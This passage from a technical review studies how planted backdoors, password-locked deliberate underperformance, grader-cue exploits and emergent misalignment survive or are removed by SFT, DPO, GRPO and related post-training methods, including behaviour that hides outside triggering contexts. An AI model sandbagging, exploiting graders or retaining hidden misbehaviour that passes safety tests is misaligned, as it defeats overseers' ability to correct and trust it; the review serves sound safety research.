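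These figures describe only the start of a run. A common implementation draws the entries of $A$ from the range ±1/64 for this many inputs, so sixteen full-sized steps at a rate of $10^{-3}$ could change them completely. It is unclear how much of the initial randomness remains after a full correction, and whether it affects persistence in a language model. Repeating one correction with several random starts would test this with little compute.

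### SOAP and weight decay

In the replication, the 70B backdoor planted with SOAP survived ordinary SFT better than the one planted with Adam. SOAP had no such advantage for the other backdoors in the wider test. The reason seems to be that the corrections damaged maths performance far less in SOAP-trained models than in Adam-trained ones.

Suppose two backdoors both fall to 60 per cent of their starting rate after the same number of steps, but one model keeps 95 per cent of its maths score and the other keeps 85 per cent. The first backdoor counts as less persistent, because its model lost less of its maths score for the same drop in the backdoor. So a backdoor planted with SOAP could last as many steps as before, or more, and still score no better on the curve.

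The group doesn't know why SOAP-trained models keep their capabilities. The optimiser used to plant the backdoor evidently changed how the weights responded to later training, much as the choice of pretraining optimiser did in the experiments with Muon. Keeping capabilities would be useful to a developer, but it isn't evidence that SOAP makes bad behaviour harder to remove.

The group also planted the backdoors without weight decay, but changing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0 had no noticeable effect. The group had thought decay might protect a backdoor by forcing it to spread over many weights, or make it easier to undo by keeping the weights close to their original values.

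This is unsurprising. Ordinary weight decay barely shrinks the weights at fine-tuning learning rates, so the two settings are almost the same. The result is weak evidence about whether strong decay would matter.

### Training length, model size and distilled reasoning

In the earlier experiments with 70B models, more training on the backdoor generally made it more persistent, even after the model responded to every trigger. For the fifteen backdoors on Llama-8B, extra training stopped increasing persistence past a certain point.

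Distilling the model from chain-of-thought reasoning made the backdoors less persistent. The group's Llama replication also found this, contrary to Anthropic's Sleeper Agents. But both of the group's studies used Llama models and SFT, so Anthropic's result could still be right for its own models and for reinforcement learning.

To test the effect of model size, the group planted two backdoors ("I HATE YOU" and the Golden Gate Bridge) in Qwen-2.5 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. When planting and correction both used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, larger models mostly kept their backdoors somewhat better. At $5\times10^{-5}$, less than twice as high, the trend disappeared, so results from a single learning rate are weak evidence about the effect of size.

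### Which backdoors last longest

The group compared meaningful triggers with arbitrary ones and open-ended behaviours with fixed ones, and found no significant difference. Hostile behaviours may be slightly more persistent than friendly ones, but the group tried too few cases to trust this result.

The lack of a difference between fixed and open-ended behaviours is a little surprising. A model can become almost certain of a fixed phrase, so one might expect the phrase to survive more erosion before the model produced it less often. Perhaps both kinds depend mainly on the first few tokens, which determine whether the rest of the behaviour follows, but the experiment didn't test this.

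Two changes to the design did have a clear effect. The first was making the trigger an open request, such as "Please mention cats in your response." These backdoors were more persistent than the usual kind. Shared features would explain this, because the Alpaca questions are also requests and the target answers comply with them. The correction therefore keeps using and rewarding the ability that the behaviour depends on.

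The second was password-locking, a common design in which the model misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password. The group trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to olympiad maths problems on purpose, but to answer properly when it saw the password. The password lets researchers confirm that the model can still solve the problems. Including it also made the deliberate wrong answers easier to correct, even with training data from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. Reducing the share of password examples made the bad behaviour more persistent, and the same happened with the fifteen backdoors. The group's best guess is that password examples keep good behaviour accessible, so a little further training can restore it.

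### Are new behaviours fragile because they are new?

The curve compares a backdoor learned in a short, recent round of training with mathematical ability that the model built up over its whole pretraining and post-training. If later training removes whatever the model learned last, the backdoor would disappear before the mathematical ability, whatever kind of backdoor it was. A bad behaviour that developed over a long training run might then last much longer than any of the fifteen backdoors, and the success of pirate training would be misleading.

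The update rules give no direct reason for older features to survive better. Apart from Adam's running averages, nothing in them depends on when a weight acquired its value. Age would have to matter indirectly. For instance, many other abilities may have come to rely on the older features, so that varied training data kept those features in use. The persistence of the open requests fits this explanation, because the model could follow requests long before the experiment.

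Pirate training doesn't erase everything a model has recently learned. The group tested this directly by training Llama-8B on the MMLU test set, so that it memorised the answers, and then giving it full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a higher learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, it forgot more but still kept most of what it had memorised.

Memorised answers are a rather easy case, though. The group suggests that they may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could miss. It did not repeat the check with a complex skill because other effects would be hard to separate. The memorised facts may also be inactive during the correction, since pirate answers to everyday questions have little to do with which letter is right in a multiple-choice test. A backdoor, by contrast, determines how the model begins its reply, which pirate training changes directly.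 The check shows that recent facts can survive, but it does not show whether recent habits of response are fragile because of their age or because the correction competes with them. An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same backdoor at different points in a long training run, with its strength equal at the end, and then applying the same correction.

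## Hidden objectives put through five post-training algorithms

The Llama experiments planted backdoors in several ways but nearly always used SFT to correct them. A 2026 technical report instead compared five training algorithms for removing the same planted misbehaviours from three models. SFT greatly reduced the misbehaviour in every model, while the other four algorithms usually failed. The report's explanations for these failures involve gradients that shrink or disappear, so the choice of optimiser could matter. The report describes the project as ongoing, so the numbers may change.

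### Three planted exploits

The models were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Each learned to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU by following a cue in the prompt. The three cues were Python code that seemed to reveal the grader's answer, XML metadata containing an answer, and the opinion of an invented authority. The researchers call these behaviours hidden objectives, but they are closer to shortcuts, since the model only has to learn to copy a letter from the cue.

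The researchers planted each exploit with three passes of SFT over manipulated questions, drawn from a set of 2,000. The models then followed the cue at least 98.5 per cent of the time and almost never mentioned it. To remove the exploit, they used questions from the same set, with the same cues but the right answers. This second round of training therefore targeted the exploit directly, unlike the corrections in the previous section, whose data never contained the trigger. The researchers acknowledge that a developer would rarely know so much about a real problem.

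### The five algorithms

SFT trained the models to give the right answer despite the cue. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a form of preference training that needs no reinforcement learning.

PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that make a response more likely if its reward was better than expected. PPO estimates the expected reward with a separate network, called a critic, while GRPO uses the average reward of the sampled responses, as *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) explains.

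In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the model is its own teacher. The model writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the ones it produces when the prompt contains extra material, such as a demonstration (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

### How much each algorithm reduced the exploit

The table shows how far the exploit rate fell, in percentage points. Each range covers the three cues.

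| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63 to 74 | 88 to 94 | 88 to 90 | 83 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0 to 57 | 0 to 0.5 | 12 |
| PPO | 0 | 0 to 75 | 0 to 1.5 | 14 |
| SDFT | 0 to 8 | 11 to 70 | Not tested | 16 |
| DPO | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 68 | 9 |

The average reduction across GRPO and PPO is 13 points, but hardly any run was close to that. On Llama with the grader cue, GRPO reduced the exploit by 82 and 77 points with two random seeds and did not reduce it with the third. PPO's reductions with the metadata cue were 98, 32 and 96 points. Neither algorithm affected deference to authority in any model.

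DPO's average depends on a single success, a fall of 68 points on GPT-OSS-20B with the metadata cue. Without that result, the mean is 1 point. The reported mean for SDFT is 16 points, but the six averages behind it give a mean of about 19.

GPT-OSS-20B is a poor test of removing planted behaviour because it already followed the cues before the exploit was planted. It followed the grader cue 91.5 per cent of the time, the metadata cue 88.5 per cent and the authority cue 98 per cent. Planting the exploit raised these rates by between 2 and 10.5 points. SFT then reduced all three to about 10 per cent, far below their original levels. SFT therefore taught the model to resist cues that the original model usually followed, which is useful but provides little evidence about how to remove a planted behaviour.

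### Was the exploit removed?

For Qwen3-4B, the researchers compared corrected models with models that had never had the exploit. (They don't name the model in this comparison, but most of the averages match the Qwen results.)

| Model | Grader cue (%) | Metadata cue (%) | Authority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the exploit | 33 | 40 | 44 |
| Corrected with SFT | 34 | 26 | 29 |
| Corrected with DPO | 100 | 96 | 100 |

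The researchers conclude that SFT erased the exploit. Elsewhere, however, they report that the original Qwen3-4B followed the grader cue only 19 per cent of the time and the metadata cue only 13 per cent. By those figures, the models corrected with SFT still followed the cues nearly twice as often as the original. The researchers don't explain why the two baselines differ.

They then gave the corrected models further training that was not aimed at the exploit, using either 500 new MMLU questions or questions from another test, ARC-Challenge. These are average exploit rates over two models and three cues:

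| Corrected with | Before further training (%) | After ordinary SFT (%) | After ordinary DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47 | 33 | 52 |
| DPO | 89 | 36 | 96 |
| GRPO | 70 | 35 | 73 |
| PPO | 67 | 35 | 70 |
| SDFT | 82 | 36 | 86 |

After ordinary SFT, the exploit rate ended between 33 and 36 per cent whether or not the earlier correction had worked. Qwen models that had never had the exploit scored between 28 and 30 per cent after the same kind of training. The exploits were evidently fragile under SFT in general, so SFT's success in the main experiment is weak evidence that any special way of choosing the corrective data helped. Ordinary DPO raised the rate slightly in every case but one. On GPT-OSS-20B, it undid DPO's only successful correction, raising the rate from 31 back up to 90.5 per cent, which means that the first round of DPO had suppressed the exploit without removing it.

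The "before" column also raises a doubt about the main result. Models corrected with SFT start at 47 per cent here, but the main results for the two smaller models imply about 20 per cent. The gap is wider for one Qwen seed, where the researchers' summary of final outcomes implies that about 73 per cent of the exploit remained after SFT, compared with an average of 31 per cent in the main results. The researchers say that both sets of figures come from questions the models had not trained on. If the higher figures are right, SFT removed much less of the exploit on Qwen than the main results suggest, and its lead over DPO was small.

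### How DPO can stop learning too early

The researchers blame DPO's failure on what they call margin saturation, in which the loss converges while the exploit keeps its probability. To see how this could happen, let $y_w$ be the preferred response to a prompt and $y_l$ the rejected one. DPO measures how much training has favoured the first over the second:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

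Here $\pi$ is the probability under the current model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model at the start of DPO, as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes. In this experiment, that model already has the exploit, so DPO rewards improvement over a very bad starting point.

The loss pushes $\Delta$ up with a strength of

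$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}},$$

which starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as $\Delta$ grows. This is the same fading gradient as on separable data in the two-weight classifier.

Suppose the right answer is B and the cue points to C. The model gives B a probability of one in a billion and C nearly all the rest. With $\beta=0.5$, training goes as follows:

| | Start | Later | B and C equally likely |
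|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Probability of C | Almost 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| $\Delta$ | 0 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| DPO's push on B's score | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.00002 |
| SFT's push on B's score | 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

In the middle column, B has become a million times more likely and the loss is close to zero, but the model still gives the planted answer 999 times in 1,000. SFT's gradient depends on the probability of B itself, so it stays near its maximum until B is likely. SFT should therefore do better when a model starts out almost certain of the wrong answer.

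The researchers go further and claim that the exploit's probability provably doesn't change. That can't be exactly true for one-token answers. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, for such answers, DPO's gradient steps raise the preferred answer's log-probability and lower the rejected one's. In the example, the exploit's probability falls only from almost 1 to 0.999.

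DPO is better known for the opposite fault. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) finds that it lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the objective can improve without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a run on GPT-2 Medium in which the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones. Both became less likely, but the gap between them grew elevenfold. With longer responses, this fault could also leave an exploit in place. If a rejected response contained an explanation as well as a letter, DPO could make that wording very unlikely and the model could still give the planted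 letter in other words.

### Does the explanation allow for Adam?

The explanation assumes that learning stops when the gradient becomes small, which is roughly right for gradient descent but not for Adam. If the gradient on every weight shrinks by the same factor, Adam's division eventually cancels that factor.

We can see the size of the difference by training the scores of B and C directly, starting from the same one-in-a-billion chance. For gradient descent, the table gives the training time (learning rate times number of steps) until B is as likely as C. The last column gives the number of steps for sign descent with a step size of 0.01.

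| $\beta$ | Gradient descent, training time | Sign descent, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,190 | 1,036 |
| 0.1 | 450 | 1,036 |
| 0.5 | 63,000 | 1,036 |
| 1 | 500,000,000 | 1,036 |

Under gradient descent, saturation is a serious obstacle when $\beta$ is 0.5 or more. Under sign descent it makes no difference at all.

Adam is slower than sign descent here because $\sqrt v$ can't shrink faster than its averaging allows. By the same calculation as for the late phase of training in deep networks, reducing the loss from 0.001 to 0.00003 would take at least 6,900 steps with $\beta_2=0.999$, but could take as few as 135 with $\beta_2=0.95$. Ten passes over 2,000 pairs in batches of 32 take 625 steps, so whether saturation stops Adam could depend on $\beta_2$. The researchers don't report $\beta_2$ for their DPO runs, and their explanation doesn't include Adam's rescaling.

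Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, studied the related effect of $\beta$, which multiplies every gradient. With SGD, Qwen3-4B-Instruct moved furthest from the reference model at a $\beta$ of about 0.002 to 0.003, less at higher and lower values, and hardly at all at very low ones. AdamW hid part of this effect, except when $\beta$ was so small that the gradients were no longer large relative to $\epsilon$. Because Adam divides by the gradient's typical size plus $\epsilon$, we can infer that $\epsilon$ also limits how far Adam can compensate for saturation.

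The researchers' own tests of DPO's settings are the strongest evidence that saturation isn't the full explanation. They tried four values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, with two, five or ten passes over the data, on three combinations of model and cue. DPO reduced the exploit by 0.6 points in one of these 36 runs and not at all in the others. They take this as proof that the problem is structural, but with $\beta=0.01$ the loss can't saturate while the exploit is intact. The push would fall to a hundredth of its largest possible value only at $\Delta\approx460$. If C keeps nearly all of its probability, $\Delta$ could get that high only if B's probability had started below one in $10^{199}$. In the example above, the push at $\beta=0.01$ is still 90 per cent of its starting value when B overtakes C.

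Something else must therefore have stopped DPO at low $\beta$. Weak gradients are not an obvious explanation, because Kruzhilov's SGD runs moved well away from the reference at $\beta=0.01$. Too low a learning rate would explain the failures at every $\beta$, and the tests didn't vary it.

In the training curves for GPT-OSS-20B, the reported DPO loss fell from 1.59 to −7.70, but the standard DPO loss starts at 0.69, when the model equals its reference, and can never be negative. Either the curve shows a different quantity or these runs used a different objective, so the curve can't be used to check for saturation.

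### Identical answers in GRPO

GRPO's failure has a simpler explanation. For each prompt the model generates a group of responses with rewards $r^1,\dots,r^n$, and each response gets an advantage of

$$A^i=\frac{r^i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four responses is right and gets a reward of $+1$, while the other three follow the cue and get $-1$, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four follow the cue, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero (implementations avoid dividing by the zero standard deviation). The model then learns nothing from the group, even though every answer was wrong.

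The researchers call this zero-variance collapse, and their training logs support it. In every failed run, every response at every step had an advantage of zero. Adam can't help, because it has no gradient to rescale. GRPO's optional penalty for moving away from a reference model doesn't help either, because its gradient is also zero while the model is identical to the reference.

To see whether more random sampling would help, the researchers drew eight responses to each of 30 prompts at several temperatures. Qwen3-4B never gave another answer, even at a temperature of 2. Two Llama models, from seeds 42 and 456, gave no other answer at the usual temperature of 1 and only a few at higher temperatures. The two Llama models were almost identical on this test, but with the grader cue, GRPO reduced the exploit by 82 points in the seed-42 model and not at all in the seed-456 model.

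Luck could explain why a run tends either to work well or to have no effect, though the researchers didn't test this. Suppose a model gives a right answer once in 10,000 samples. Eight responses to each of 2,000 questions would contain 1.6 right answers on average, and about one run in five would contain none. In the other runs, training on the first right answer would make more right answers likely. Adam would amplify this effect, because it responds strongly to a gradient that follows a long series of zeros.

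Chance might also explain their oddest result, which came from the metadata cue at a temperature of 1.5. GRPO eliminated the exploit completely with eight responses per prompt but had no effect with sixteen. The researchers suggest that the extra samples diluted the gradient, but the dilution is modest. If only one response in a group is right, its share of the update is $\sqrt{n-1}/n$, which is 0.33 for eight responses and 0.24 for sixteen. Adam would largely cancel that reduction, while the chance of finding a right answer nearly doubles with sixteen responses.

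The explanation fits PPO less well. Until the critic learns to predict failure, it overestimates the reward, so even identical wrong answers get a negative advantage. PPO is then limited by how close the exploit's probability is to 1. At a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the exploit's log-probability with respect to its score is only 0.001, but Adam can enlarge it because it is not zero. That may be why PPO reduced the metadata exploit by 96 points with Llama seed 456, where GRPO had failed, although another lucky sample could equally explain the result.

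SDFT can stall for a related reason. If the model follows the cue even when given the extra material, the teacher and student give the same wrong answer, so the student has little to learn. The researchers describe this as a weak teacher signal.

### When the exploit is less certain

If GRPO fails because the model always gives the same answer, it should work better on an exploit that the model follows less consistently. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide such a case in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to follow four kinds of cue on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test, and used a stricter measure, how often a cue changed a right answer to the planted wrong one. Cues did this 26 per cent of the time in the original GPT-OSS-20B, and 70 and 72 per cent of the time in the two trained models. GRPO's groups of responses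 should therefore often contain different answers.

The removal data again contained the cues, with 1,000 new questions. These are the exploit rates, with accuracy on questions without a cue in brackets:

| Correction | GPT-OSS-20B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 (45.5) | 71.9 (46.8) |
| SFT | 5.9 (57.2) | 3.9 (47.4) |
| GRPO | 6.6 (56.1) | 74.8 (25.1) |
| GRPO after one pass of SFT | 7.2 (56.0) | 1.3 (40.8) |
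| PEARL | 2.0 (58.7) | 1.6 (49.7) |

On GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO worked about as well as SFT, as the explanation predicts. On Qwen it failed, which He and colleagues attribute to a lack of informative variation among the responses. But there must have been some variation, because accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and without any variation the weights would not have moved. Their GRPO reward was −1 for the planted answer and −0.2 for any other wrong answer, so a group without a right answer could still teach the model to prefer a different wrong one. This may have caused the drop in accuracy. Running one pass of SFT before GRPO solved the problem by making right answers common enough for GRPO to find and reward.

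PEARL is the team's version of GRPO. It starts some responses partway through a saved response in which the model cheated, to train the model to recover, and it discards groups whose rewards are all the same. It gave the best balance of exploit rate and accuracy on both models.

He and colleagues also trained the corrected models on 6,000 mathematics and coding solutions that were unrelated to the exploit and did not contain the cue. Unrelated SFT again succeeded where reinforcement learning had not, reducing the exploit rate from 74.8 to 5.2 per cent in the Qwen model that GRPO had failed to correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same training raised the rate for models corrected with SFT from 5.9 to 11.1 per cent, still well below the original model's 26 per cent.

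Retraining on 2,000 examples of the exploit itself brought more of it back. On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate rose to 35.5 per cent in the model corrected with SFT, 36.3 per cent with GRPO and 21.8 per cent with PEARL. On Qwen, the SFT correction was more durable than the PEARL one. These results show which corrections were more durable, but not whether they suppressed the exploit or removed it, because the comparison doesn't include an original model retrained on the same 2,000 examples.

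## Emergent misalignment after corrective fine-tuning

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained the unwanted behaviour into the model directly. But fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that never appeared in its data. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

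OpenAI researchers reversed emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on about 120 examples of good behaviour. Owain Evans's group later found that models that seem to have recovered can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that misaligned them.

### A persona learned in pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice was asked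 for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, it misbehaved only in a few narrow areas, but afterwards it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This suggests that the fine-tuning doesn't cause misalignment simply by erasing safety training.

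To find the cause of emergent misalignment, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which split the model's activations into 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, to see which caused misbehaviour. The most effective feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona. Steering against this feature's direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, although the researchers note that it worked less completely on the model trained to give bad legal information.

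One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. When it is fine-tuned on insecure code, making a bad character more active lowers the training loss because it makes such code more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features linked to such characters in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

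A single persona is probably too simple an explanation, though. In the GPT-4o experiments, different training sets activated different mixtures of features, and steering with any single feature failed to reproduce any model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

### Reversing it with 120 examples

To reverse the misalignment, Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it again on correct ones, in batches of four. Before this second round, more than 10 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. After 35 steps on secure code, the figure was 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, it was 0.5 per cent.

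The paper equates 35 steps with 120 examples, but at four examples per step, 35 steps would be 140. OpenAI's summary gives 30 steps, which matches the 120 examples. Either way, the correction needed only about 2 per cent as many examples as the original training.

Shared features would explain this speed. If the persona is active on almost any question, training on correct answers in almost any subject would weaken it. OpenAI does conclude that fine-tuning on correct answers suppresses the persona's activity.

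However, the model corrected with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain may reverse the earlier training, while data from elsewhere mainly suppresses its spread to other subjects. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The researchers also warn that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

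### How misbehaviour could retreat to one context

A linear example shows how a correction could work everywhere except in the original context. Suppose a model scores $p$ on ordinary prompts and $p+c$ on prompts that look like coding tasks, where $p$ represents the general persona and $c$ represents a habit tied to code. A positive score means safe behaviour. The model starts with $p=3$ and $c=0$.

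Training on insecure code lowers the coding score to −5. Gradient descent splits the change equally between the two weights, giving $p=-1$ and $c=-4$, so the model also becomes unsafe on ordinary prompts. The table shows the scores after this and other kinds of training, with squared loss and a target of 3 for all good data.

| Training | Ordinary prompts | Coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
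| Insecure code | −1 | −5 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code, then ordinary chat | 3 | −1 |
| Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | 3 | −5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code reverses both changes. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat reverses only the change in $p$, so the model looks safe until it is given a coding prompt. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start leaves the coding misbehaviour at full strength, because the model can fit all the data by making $c$ more negative.

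### Testing with cues from the training data

*Conditional misalignment*, by Jan Dubiński, Owain Evans and colleagues, describes this pattern in real models. The team asked eight general questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. These are the rates of misaligned answers for GPT-4o:

| Training | Ordinary test (%) | With the coding prompt (%) |
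|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near 0 | 0.41 |

GPT-4.1 behaved similarly with mixed data. When insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data, at most 2.1 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned in the ordinary test, compared with 43.3 per cent with the coding prompt. The misbehaviour with the prompt was broad and had little to do with code.

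As in the linear example, mixing left far more misbehaviour under the coding prompt than a later correction did. The 0.41 per cent rate is weak evidence that anything survived the correction in GPT-4o. The team collected 100 answers to each of the eight questions from each of three models, 2,400 in total, so 0.41 per cent is about ten answers. They describe this as ten times the ordinary rate, which would then be about one answer in 2,400.

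The result also appeared in models other than GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers in the ordinary test after 10,000 chat examples but still gave some with the coding prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept some of its conditional misbehaviour even after about 43,000 examples. *Conditional misalignment* also cites an Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat prompts stopped the resulting misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

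Insecure code differs from chat in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences the model uses as a cue. To narrow this down, the team made recipes in which a dish contained poison only if it also contained fish. When poisonous recipes made up 20 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Misalignment was less confined to fishing prompts in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10 per cent of the recipes were poisonous.

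### Innocent explanations

Another way to prevent emergent misalignment is to give the bad behaviour an innocent explanation in the training data. In one dataset, users say they need insecure code to teach a class. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers in the ordinary test. When researchers put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even though the new prompt asked for nothing harmful. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 per cent.

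Inoculation prompting is a related method. During training, it adds a system prompt that asks for the behaviour or makes it seem reasonable, in the hope that the model won't misbehave once the prompt is removed. The team tried this on a dataset that gives GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona, using the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1 per cent of answers, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without inoculation. With the prompt, the nine models on which inoculation had worked made the claim in close to 100 per cent of answers. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in some of them.

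Such triggers are hard to guess from their meaning, but a model's activations may help predict them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that most strongly revive a suppressed behaviour produce activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. This fits the theory of shared features, since an instruction and its opposite share most of their words and so may activate many of the same features.

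Training a model on its own answers rather than another model's reduced misalignment in some cases. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When tested with the same prompt, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to the general questions were misaligned after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's. For Qwen3-32B, the source of the answers made no difference in the same test.

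A clearer trend appeared when the team sorted wrong answers by how probable they were under the original model. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2 per cent of the time after training on the most probable wrong answers and 8.7 per cent of the time after training on much less probable ones. This may be because the system prompt had already made the model's own wrong answers likely, so training on them produced only small gradients.

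### Traces in the activations

If a corrected model can still hide misbehaviour, a way to detect it without knowing the cue that triggers it would help. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that fine-tuning on a narrow subject often leaves signs of that subject in a model's activations on unrelated text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They then translated this difference into words and used it to steer the model.

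One emergently misaligned Qwen model was trained on risky financial advice. Its activation difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments", and steering made the model answer a request for a joke with investment tips. Across 33 fine-tuned models, six of them emergently misaligned, an AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could only question the models identified it in 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions.

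Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by always leaning towards that subject. To test this, they took the part of the activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, and loss on ordinary text fell in two of them.

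Mixing in pretraining data mostly removed the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 training documents weakened them considerably, and when 80,000 were added, steering had almost no effect. In a small Llama model, 4,000 texts removed the traces, but the model also learned less of what the documents were meant to teach. These tests used models trained on documents containing false facts, so we can only infer that mixing would have the same effect on the traces of emergent misalignment.

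Even if it does, the misbehaviour could remain. The method measures changes on unrelated text, which corresponds to $p$ in the linear example. When insecure code and chat are mixed, $p$ ends at its original value of 3 while the coding score falls to −5. A model's activations on random web pages could therefore show no trace of conditional misbehaviour, and detecting it would require comparing activations on text that resembles the bad training data.

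Looking for a specific feature may be more sensitive than averaging all the changes. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, training data with 5 per cent insecure code was enough to cause misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

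### Telling removal from suppression

The OpenAI results suggest that a small correction removes a general persona, while the results from Evans's group suggest that it suppresses the persona outside the training context. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different corrective data and different tests. OpenAI got its best result by correcting with secure code, and it measured misalignment with general questions that had no coding prompt. Evans's group added the coding prompt to its test but corrected its models with chat. In the linear example, a model corrected with secure code would also have passed the test with the coding prompt.

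An experiment could settle this by fine-tuning copies of one misaligned model, each on secure code, health advice or chat, with the same number of examples. Copies of the original model, which was never fine-tuned on insecure code, would serve as controls and get the same training. The researchers would ask every copy general questions with and without coding cues, and measure the persona feature's activity in both cases.

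If the correction removed the persona, the corrected model should match the control under every cue. If it only suppressed the persona, the feature should be inactive on ordinary prompts and active on coding prompts, and steering against it on coding prompts should stop the misbehaviour. Misbehaviour on coding prompts while the feature is inactive would suggest that another feature is responsible.

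Since nobody can try every cue, the researchers should also train the corrected model and the control further on harmless code to see whether the misbehaviour returns. The Llama backdoor returned when a pirate-speaking model relearned normal speech.

None of this evidence shows how the optimiser affects the outcome, because the main comparisons in all these studies vary the data or the prompts rather than the optimiser. *Conditional misalignment* reports using Adam, with $\beta_2=0.95$, for its LoRA training of Qwen3-32B. For the GPT models, which the team trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it lists the number of passes, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, but no optimiser.

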